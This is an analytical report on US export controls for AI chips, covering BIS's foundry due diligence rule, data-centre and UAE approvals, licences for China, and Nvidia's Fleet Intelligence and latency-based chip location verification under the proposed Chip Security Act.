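TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered it to stop sending China chips of seven nanometres or below that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Two unnamed people told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. Since the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, a $1 billion penalty would imply at least $500 million of chips, or about $170 for each of Heim's three million. BIS does not always ask for the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million, about 27% of the value of the more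 than $1.1 billion of drives it had shipped to Huawei.

TSMC does not appear to have settled. The $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay in February 2026 was the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). Only Seagate's was higher, so TSMC cannot have agreed to pay BIS more than $252 million by then.

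### Presumed to be an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), often called the foundry due diligence rule, took effect on 16 January 2025. Foundries had to comply from the end of that month.

The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if they are made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. This includes many ordinary phone and computer chips, but the foundry must presume that each one is a controlled data-centre chip. Such a chip has a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance is high for its size. (An H100 has 15,832.) Unless the foundry can rebut the presumption, it must follow all the licensing rules for a controlled chip.

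The same presumption applies to a packaging company, which mounts the finished pieces of silicon, called dies, in the protective package that goes into a computer. It does not apply to anyone who buys the chip afterwards.

BIS wrote that a statement from the end user or another party to the deal is not enough, except through the routes in the rule. This is close to the opposite of its general guidance, which lets a seller who has seen no red flags take the customer's word. There are four kinds of firm whose word can rebut the presumption:

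| Who vouches for the chip | What that firm states | Did BIS approve it by name? | Quarterly report to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | The chip's performance | Yes | No |
| Authorised designer | The chip's performance | No | Yes |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries | The transistor count | Not required | No |
| Approved packaging company | The transistor count | Yes | No |

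The original list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. The list of approved packaging companies has 24, including TSMC.

An authorised designer needs no individual approval. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. It must also give the foundry the information for the quarterly reports. BIS meant this status to be temporary. Under the original timetable, a designer that wanted to be authorised after 13 April 2026 would have had to apply for full approval, and its status would have lapsed 180 days after it applied.

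Ordinary reliance has none of the safeguards in the last two columns and usually no physical measurement, but no row of the table combines all of these. BIS has vetted an approved designer, but the foundry still accepts its datasheet. The packaging company's count is better evidence than a datasheet, but the rule does not require anyone to send it to BIS routinely.

### Counting transistors

A packaging company or foundry can rebut the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The published rule gives no figure for 2028. For comparison, Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

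Nobody has to count them one by one. The firm multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre (an invented figure), a die of 200 square millimetres has at most

200 × 100 million = 20 billion.

One such die passes, but two in the same package total 40 billion and fail. The limit applies to the finished package because BIS was worried that a customer would order a modest die from the foundry and hire someone else to package it into something much more powerful.

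The calculation assumes that the designer has filled the die as densely as possible, so the result may be well above the true number. A firm whose chip fails can try again with software that estimates the count from the design file. The simple method will sometimes stop a harmless chip, but it should hardly ever pass one that is over the limit, provided the firm has the right dies and areas. A check on a customer's identity has no such margin of safety. It can also go out of date suddenly if the customer gets a new owner, whereas the number of transistors in a finished package is fixed.

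The transistor count is only a proxy for performance. BIS has already abandoned a limit of 50 billion as too high, and designers may eventually make a useful AI chip with fewer than 30 billion. The limit also applies to each package, so it doesn't stop a customer from buying many packages that each fall below it.

### The vetting form

For each authorised designer, the foundry fills in a form with 21 yes-or-no questions and sends it to BIS. An unexplained "yes" is a red flag. Some questions are quick to answer, such as whether the company lacks a website or has a telephone number from the wrong country. Others take more research, such as whether any company in the designer's corporate family is headquartered in China, whether senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a blacklisted company, and whether the quantity ordered is too large for the designer.

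Sophgo would have failed at once because it is Chinese. A Taiwanese designer that secretly passes on someone else's design would be a better test of the form. None of the 21 questions is about who created the design. A foundry might still notice that an uninvolved company in a third country is paying, or that the designer refuses to discuss the end users, both of which are on the form.

The foundry also reports the name and quantity of each controlled or presumed-controlled chip it sold to the designer that quarter. Very few foundries can make such chips, so BIS can see much of the market from a handful of reports, and it could notice a small designer placing large orders at two foundries. But each report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, so a foundry that ships a chip on the first day of a quarter has four months to report it.

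### Where a false answer could get through

The Sophgo problem remains wherever a designer's statement is enough. If an approved or authorised designer passes on another company's design and understates its performance, the foundry can use the false datasheet to rebut the presumption. Counting the transistors might expose the lie, since the count doesn't depend on who designed the chip, but the foundry needs only one of the routes and can skip the count. BIS argues that companies in the eligible places are less likely to lie, and it still expects foundries to check them. Its argument is plausible on average, but someone looking for a front company would look for one more willing to lie than average.

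Packaging companies have a different weakness, because the customer whose chip they assess may also be paying them, as with the auditors in Gujarat. But an approved packaging company could lose its place on the list, and a good deal of business with it. A foundry could also compare the packaging company's reports with its own deliveries. If it delivered 100,000 dies and the packaging company reports 50,000 finished packages with one die in each, the foundry should ask what happened to the other dies, since defects would probably explain only some of them.

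The lists can go out of date. BIS chose the first packaging companies using open sources and other information available to the government. Later applicants must describe their ownership, promise to keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A listed company must tell BIS about a change of control or any other material change, and BIS can suspend the company or remove it from the list. If a company doesn't report a change of control, a foundry could keep relying on an approval that BIS gave when the company had different owners.

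### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most of the US chip industry, sent BIS its objections in March 2025. The most awkward objection is about timing. When a designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the wafer. The package is not finished by then, so the packaging company can only attest to what it plans to make, not to what it has measured. The association wanted BIS to drop the attestation in these cases. Requiring a second attestation after packaging would keep more of the protection, but it would come too late to stop the wafer from leaving the foundry.

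The association also asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, or at least for those without high-bandwidth memory or something equivalent. It requested a second exemption for wafers on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes, capped if necessary at 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer. Both requests seem reasonable, since a few hundred prototype dies are too few to equip a data centre.

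A request to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count is harder to grant. These have no function in the circuit and only help the factory make an even surface. But a firm would need the design file to tell them apart from working transistors, and some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse that file. The association also pointed out that a company can qualify for the packaging list by testing chips, even though testing alone cannot confirm how many transistors they have. It also asked BIS to state whether a listed company's subsidiaries count as approved.

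### Fewer routes since November 2026

BIS's November 2026 rule also tightened the foundry rule. According to the National Law Review, designers can no longer use either of the routes based on a transistor count if they are located in, or their ultimate parent is headquartered in, Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers must generally be approved or authorised instead. Its account mentions none of the exemptions that the industry had requested.

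In October 2026, a Singaporean start-up that had designed a phone chip with 8 billion transistors could have had an approved packaging company attest to the count, and the foundry could have shipped the chip without a licence. The count no longer helps, and because Singapore is outside the country groups for authorised designers, the start-up apparently needs BIS's approval or its foundry needs a licence. A Chinese designer has fewer options, because a company whose ultimate parent is in China could not apply for approval under the 2025 rule.

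If a chip exceeds the performance threshold and its designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to send it to any destination. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot be authorised and will need approval if they do not already have it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories in other countries. The Korean journalist 이형두 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the aim more bluntly as stopping Chinese firms from getting chips through shell companies. He also reports concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business.

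For these designers, BIS now considers who designed the chip rather than what the chip is. The change makes sense if BIS doubted the attestations or thought the limits too generous. If the counts are accurate and the limits are right, it mostly burdens designers of harmless chips.

### Checking a tenant instead of a chip

Parts of the foundry rule would also work for rented computing power. BIS could name the firms whose customer checks a chip seller may accept, and require large data centres to report their biggest customers every quarter. The reports would be especially useful for data centres, because their customers can change after the chips arrive. There are far more neoclouds than advanced foundries, but a size threshold would keep the number of reports manageable.

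A data centre can measure how much computing power each account uses as reliably as a packaging company can measure a die, but it cannot identify as reliably who is behind the account. The nearest equivalent to the cautious transistor estimate is to treat all capacity used by unidentified users as if a restricted customer were using it, but this fails if a customer gives a convincing false name.

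An approved checker of tenants would therefore need outside evidence, such as confirmation from the bank that pays the bills, and would have to repeat the check periodically. Even then, its result would be a judgment that a chip seller could not reproduce by measuring and multiplying.

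## Government approval of data centres and buyers

In October 2024 BIS offered to vet foreign data centres itself. A data centre that passed would go on a public list, and any seller could then ship advanced chips to it without a licence. Relying on this list is legally much safer than relying on another firm's approval, because BIS could hardly punish a seller for trusting BIS's own list. However, a listing is only as reliable as evidence about the buyer as the officials' check and the information they had.

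### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

BIS already had a Validated End-User programme for companies in China and India. Its members included Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*. The new rule (Federal Register, 2024) added a version for data centres in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries in Country Group D:5.

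An applicant had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it. It also had to disclose its dealings with organisations on US restricted lists, and explain who could enter the building, who could log in to the machines and, if it was a cloud provider, how it managed its tenants' identities. Another document set out how much computing power each kind of use required, so officials could have questioned an order for 10,000 chips from a data centre whose planned uses required 2,000.

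The applicant's government had to assure the United States that the data centre would use the technology safely, so a well-run data centre could fail to get approval if its government would not negotiate. According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decided on applications and could require a site visit first. It could also attach conditions, such as limiting the computing power that the data centre provided to "entities or countries of concern".

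Checks would have continued after approval. The data centre had to report twice a year which chips it held, when they had arrived, who was using them and for what. It also had to report any material change promptly and let US officials review its records on site. Each seller had to obtain a certificate from the data centre before its first shipment, and give the data centre a written list of what it was sending. An inspector could have used those lists to choose which machines to look for. The data centre could not move chips to another building unless BIS had authorised that building for the same company.

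Sellers would have seen very little of the information behind an approval. Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024) explains that a shipment had to match the data centre's name, address and eligible items on the public list. The customer list went only to the government. A lender or cloud customer could have learned from the public entry that officials had approved the data centre, but not who its tenants were.

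A subsidiary's membership also did not show that its whole corporate group obeyed export law. Applied Materials made unlicensed shipments through Korea in 2021 and 2022, and its Chinese subsidiary was still on the list that BIS published with the rule. The subsidiary's approval covered only what it could receive at its own sites, so the violations do not show that BIS had misjudged it.

There is no public sign that BIS approved any data centre under the new programme, and an approved one would have appeared on the published list. BIS expected only about ten applications. In January 2025, less than four months after the programme opened, the AI Diffusion Rule split it into universal and national versions with different conditions, according to Mondaq. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and Katten confirms that the November 2026 rule abolished the programme. So it remains unknown whether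 data centres would have submitted honest customer lists or officials would have read the reports.

### The January 2026 rule for sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to send advanced chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces the presumption of refusal.

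The exporter has to certify a long list of facts, and the evidence for them comes from very different places:

| What the exporter certifies | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The chip's performance | The exporter's specifications, which an independent laboratory tests |
| Sales to China will not delay orders from US customers | The exporter's supply data |
| China's total will not exceed half of what US customers have received, measured in TPP | The exporter's sales records |
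| No prohibited military or listed user will get the chips or remote access to them | Mostly the buyer |
| The buyer has procedures for checking its own customers | The buyer's description of them |
| The names of remote users from China and seven other places | The buyer, or another party that knows them |
| A cloud provider will not pass trained models to undisclosed users | The buyer's promise |
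| The site is physically secure | The exporter's description, presumably from the buyer |

Before each shipment leaves the United States, the laboratory chooses a representative sample of the chips and measures their TPP, their memory bandwidth, how fast they exchange data with other chips, and how much memory is in each package. It then certifies that none of these exceeds the figure in the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

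Laboratory testing of a sample of chips is a good way to stop an exporter from sending a more powerful chip than the licence allows. Chips of the same model are nearly identical, so a small sample is good evidence about the whole batch. But the test checks only the product. If it had applied to the servers in the Supermicro case, the laboratory could have certified every chip correctly without learning anything about the buyer.

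BIS described the testing in a press release as verifying the product's "performance and security". The rule lists no security test, so a firm that read only the press release could easily assume the laboratory had tested the product's security.

The rule requires no comparable test of the buyer's customer checks. The exporter must obtain a description of the procedures and pass it to BIS, but nobody has to try them out or look at a sample of customer files. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. That could include visits, but in practice its officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

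A false customer list is also a problem for the exporter, which has certified facts that it may know only from the buyer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns of this "certification risk". The exporter therefore has a reason to question the buyer, but little power to find out whether the answers are true. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) advises data centres not to take "false comfort" in self-certifications, and says that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them.

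This kind of licence does not help other sellers much. It covers one exporter's sale, so a second exporter needs its own licence. At most, the second exporter learns that BIS found the buyer's paperwork acceptable for a less powerful chip.

### Approvals for the Gulf

G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Core42 is its cloud business. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies announced an assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that covered compliance with trade and security laws. The companies did not explain in the announcement how G42 would identify customers, who would test its checks or what would happen after a breach, so other sellers could not tell from it how good the safeguards were.

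In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Morgan Lewis reports that the administration's Middle Eastern licences carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Export licences are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies must report or whether they must name their customers.

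BIS made the UAE approvals easier to see in July 2026 by publishing a list in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A seller needs no licence under the rules for that destination if the final recipient and all the end users are on the list. It includes UAE government agencies, G42, Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. The approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. No Saudi companies are on the list. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule kept an exception for preapproved entities in the UAE, and the July list presumably still identifies them.

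The requirement that "all end users" be approved may be less strict than it sounds, because it is unclear whether a cloud company's customers count as end users. If they did, G42 could rent chips to almost nobody outside the list. BIS more likely means whoever receives and operates the chips, in which case the list does not show who rents them.

BIS notes that approval does not override its controls on particular users and uses, so a seller still has to ask about them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes, for example, that chips for a company with a Chinese parent still need a licence. These controls include the November rule on remote access. If G42 rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese group, the rental would exceed the rule's threshold, and a seller that knew about it would apparently need a licence despite G42's approval.

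Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The published criteria are US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined". The rule has no equivalent of the data-centre programme's customer lists, site reviews or half-yearly reports. The government may have imposed such duties privately, but a seller cannot tell from the list.

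BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so a seller cannot use the list to tell whether a warehouse in Dubai belongs to either company.

G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless by then they become "U.S. companies", win approval under the new process or get an extension from BIS. The rule does not define a US company. Becoming one would make it easier for American prosecutors to pursue G42, but would not change who rents its chips. Aivres and RiCloud are both American companies, but a seller had to look at each one's parent to learn anything important.

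### Who checks, and who can see the result

| | Data-centre programme (abolished) | Licences for China | UAE list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Four departments, with assurances from the host government | BIS and other agencies review the application; a laboratory tests the chips; the buyer checks its own users | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting two other officials |
| How often | Before approval, then half-yearly reports and periodic reviews | At each application; the laboratory tests every shipment | Once, under the published rule; two approvals expire in April 2027 |
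| What another seller can see | Name, address and eligible items | Normally nothing | Name and type of approval |
| On a breach | BIS can change, suspend or revoke the approval | Penalties under export law; BIS can also disqualify the laboratory | The rule sets out no special procedure, but BIS can amend the list |

Of the three, the data-centre programme had the best design for relying firms, because officials would have seen the customers' names and continued to see them. The UAE list is the easiest to use but gives the least information about why anyone was added to it.

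### One check or twenty

Suppose a prohibited buyer approaches 20 sellers (all the numbers here are invented). Each spends $20,000 on a check that misses 30% of such buyers, and the errors are independent. The sellers spend $400,000 between them, and on average six of them agree to sell. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7²⁰ = 99.9%.

If a government agency instead spends $300,000 on one investigation that the buyer fails 95% of the time, on average only one of the twenty sellers supplies it, and the total cost is lower. An agency can also demand documents that a seller cannot.

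The disadvantage is that if the agency wrongly approves a buyer, all 20 sellers may supply it, and none has much reason to check the buyer again. With separate checks, 14 sellers would have refused, and one of them might have told BIS why. If the agency hurries and also misses 30%, the average number of sellers who supply the buyer returns to six, but there is now a 30% chance that all 20 do.

The case for central approval depends on whether BIS can investigate thoroughly. Congress raised its budget by 23% for the 2026 financial year and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS expected the China rule to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year, but each approval also creates years of monitoring, and since November BIS has had to handle licences for most sales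 to five more countries. The 30-day limit on UAE decisions leaves little time to visit a data centre and trace the owners of its customers.

Governments also approve buyers for reasons unrelated to the buyers' honesty. BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by citing the country's military cooperation and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* reports that the chip approvals depended on the UAE renewing its commitment to match them with investment in American AI infrastructure. These may be good reasons for a trade agreement, but they aren't evidence about who will use G42's machines. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, views the decision more favourably.

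The US government also earns money from approved sales to China. Morrison Foerster describes a 25% tariff on certain chips that enter the United States on their way to approved customers abroad. Chips made in Taiwan must pass through American customs because the laboratory has to test them in the United States. A $1 billion order could therefore bring in $250 million. This means the agency is not quite as disinterested as the case for central approval assumes. Its conflict of interest is still weaker than a reseller's, because the officials who review the application do not keep the money and the government can survive without it.

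One advantage of a central list over sellers' private files is that it can spread a correction as fast as a mistake. If Megaspeed had needed to be on a public list of approved buyers, BIS could have removed the company as soon as Nvidia privately dropped it, and so stopped licence-free sales by every law-abiding seller at once. Removal would not have recovered the chips Megaspeed already had.

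## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and proposals to verify chip location

Once chips have left the seller, people outside the data centre can't easily tell whether the chips are still in it. Site visits are occasional, and the visits to Megaspeed and to Supermicro's customer left doubts about what the visitors had seen. Nvidia and many members of Congress now want to use evidence from the chips themselves. Nvidia already offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are running. Such a report can be much better evidence than an end-use certificate, but it covers the chip rather than the people a customer check is mostly about.

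### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring large numbers of chips. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026.

The data centre's staff install a small program, called an agent, on each server. They enrol the server using a token, a temporary password created on Nvidia's website. The server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The agent records the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory and errors, as well as the server's drivers, disks and network use. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can't change the server's settings, and has published the source code so that customers can see what it sends.

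The data go to an Nvidia cloud service, where the customer's staff can view them. The service keeps them for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. It is less clear how much of the data Nvidia's own staff look at. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. A lender told that a data centre "runs Fleet Intelligence" should therefore not assume that anyone at Nvidia is looking for missing chips.

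The integrity check, which runs daily or on demand, is probably the most useful part for another firm. A recent Nvidia chip contains a secret key, and a certificate links that key to Nvidia. The agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and settings, signed with the chip's key. An Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip is switched on. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200s that BIS may license for China.

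*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile networks, points out that Nvidia's integrity check covers firmware and "says nothing about physical location". Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a location field for each machine but don't explain how the software fills it in. Customers originally sorted their machines into locations themselves, but the agent has done this since version 1.4.1.

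An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software could estimate a chip's approximate location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of a report in The Register, lists network delay among the data that the agent collects and signs with the chip's certificate.

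### From an option to a condition of supply

As long as the service was voluntary, it was a weak defence against smuggling because operators could decline to take part, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

Fleet Intelligence has since become harder to decline. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg, that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. It was unclear whether existing partners had to as well. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require every neocloud outside the United States to use the service, so that customers could "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. This requirement is public, unlike Nvidia's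 verbal condition that cloud companies earn 51% of their revenue outside China, so a lender can at least ask a neocloud whether it complies.

Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for refusing. The requirement apparently would not apply to a Californian company with a Chinese parent, such as RiCloud AI. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips, which may be fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by Bloomberg's count.

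### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification by response time needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. It works in three steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number, signed so that the chip can recognise the sender.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and notes how long the answer took.

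No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of the signal × round-trip time / 2.

Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km

away. Light is slower in glass fibre, at about 200,000 km a second, so if the whole route is fibre the limit falls to 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because it assumes nothing about the cables.

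If the landmark server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, since even Hainan, in the far south, is nearly 2,000 km away. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in northern Vietnam, because the border is less than 150 km from Hanoi. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip was on the Vietnamese side. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also identifies borders as places where a location check needs unusual accuracy.

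In practice the limit is loose, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment queues messages, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds (an invented figure), that alone adds 300 km to the limit. A slow answer leaves the location unverified, because the chip may be far away or the line may have been busy. The server can then try again.

Using several landmark servers can narrow the area where a chip might be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes drawing a circle around each server and looking for the chip where the circles overlap. More elaborate methods calculate the chip's most likely location, but they depend on assumptions about how directly the cables run. An investigator should be more willing to rely on circles whose size is calculated from the speed of light, because they don't require those assumptions.

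The location check works only if each chip has a different secret key, the key never leaves the chip, and someone has recorded which key belongs to which serial number. Otherwise, a fast answer shows only that something holding the key is nearby. The random number must also be new each time, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

### Accuracy and cost

There is little published evidence on how accurately these methods locate chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on H100s. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its software could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a measured location error for chips in working data centres, and there is no public sign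 that the US government ran a pilot in 2026.

Researchers differ on how soon the method could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) called it "relatively low precision" and expected it to take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald think governments and companies could introduce it in about a year, and rate its effectiveness as high. They accept that smugglers may find ways around it, but think it is worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive. A low-precision method can still be effective here because telling Malaysia from Shanghai doesn't take much precision.

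Cost is a poor reason to delay chip location verification. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia took in $12.5 million of revenue about every 20 minutes.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

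Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. If the bill becomes law this month, the requirement could arrive as late as December 2027.

The mechanism need not involve response times. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives. A seller told that a data centre's chips "comply with the Chip Security Act" would so have to ask how their location is verified, because the method might be a signed response every hour or an inventory once a year.

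In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The Supermicro case supports this objection, since the preparations allegedly began before the BIS officer arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Two weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would make location reports a condition for foreign neoclouds, which makes Foster's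 account easier to believe.

The bill would also require chip makers to share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This rule might have required Nvidia to tell the Commerce Department in June 2025 why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. It would not necessarily have helped other sellers, who would have learned of Nvidia's report only if the department acted on it.

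### Verifying a chip and verifying a user

The signed data answer some of the questions in a customer check well and others not at all:

| Question | What the data can establish |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia chip, and is it running? | Yes, for Blackwell and later |
| Is it near the declared site? | Yes, if it answers a landmark server fast enough |
| How heavily does someone use it? | Yes, from the workload figures |
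| Who rents it? | At most, the name on an account |
| Who owns the renter? | No |
| Where are the chips that are still in boxes? | No |

In the Supermicro case, an auditor could have switched on a few of the units in the warehouses and used their signed responses, rather than labels or photographs, to check whether they were the ones Supermicro had sold.

The data would have shown nothing wrong in the INF Tech case, because Indosat's racks were in Jakarta, where they were supposed to be, regardless of who rented them.

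Nvidia seems to recognise this limit, since it deals with users separately. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia is asking neoclouds for assurances that restricted companies will not use the chips remotely. Nvidia is still relying on the neocloud's word about who the users are.

A count of running chips can still help to check what a data centre tells its supplier. Suppose the data centre says that a Chinese group rents 4,000 of its 10,000 chips, or 40%. If only 7,000 chips are running, including the group's 4,000, the group has 57% of the computing power in use. BIS's reading of section 744.23 applies to a user with more than half, so the supplier would need to find out about the other 3,000 chips before relying on the 40% figure.

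### Comparing chips sold with chips reporting in

The most direct use of Fleet Intelligence in a customer check is to compare the chips a customer has bought with those that report:

unexplained chips = bought − reporting − declared in storage − failed or returned.

Suppose a data centre has bought 10,000 chips, of which 9,200 report, and it says another 600 are in boxes. That leaves 200 unaccounted for. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, about 45 of the 10,000 chips would fail in a year, so about 155 would still be unexplained.

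A visitor could ask to see those 155 by serial number, then open a random sample of the boxes. If Megaspeed's chips had been enrolled, this would also have been a good way to investigate the gap between its imported and installed chips.

Some discrepancies will be innocent, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions before accusing anyone. Nvidia's release notes list two faults, since fixed, that could have made a count wrong. The inventory showed duplicate serial numbers for one Blackwell product, the GB200, and a server could fail to report at all if the software couldn't detect one of its chips.

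Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report signed with an Nvidia certificate. A lender could accept the signature as evidence that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the customer enrolled every chip it bought, so the lender would still need purchase records from each server maker. Comparing reports over time may also help, because machines that the service removes after a long period offline still appear in the reports.

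Chips that are switched off cannot answer a landmark server, so response times cannot show where they are during shipping and storage. This gap is serious because much of the trouble with Megaspeed concerned closed boxes. For such chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. BIS would choose serial numbers from a register of chips and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or commercial office, which would return it after inspection. BIS has no such register yet, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

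### Security, privacy and sovereignty

Nvidia's main public objection has been to giving anyone remote control over its chips. In August 2025 it wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

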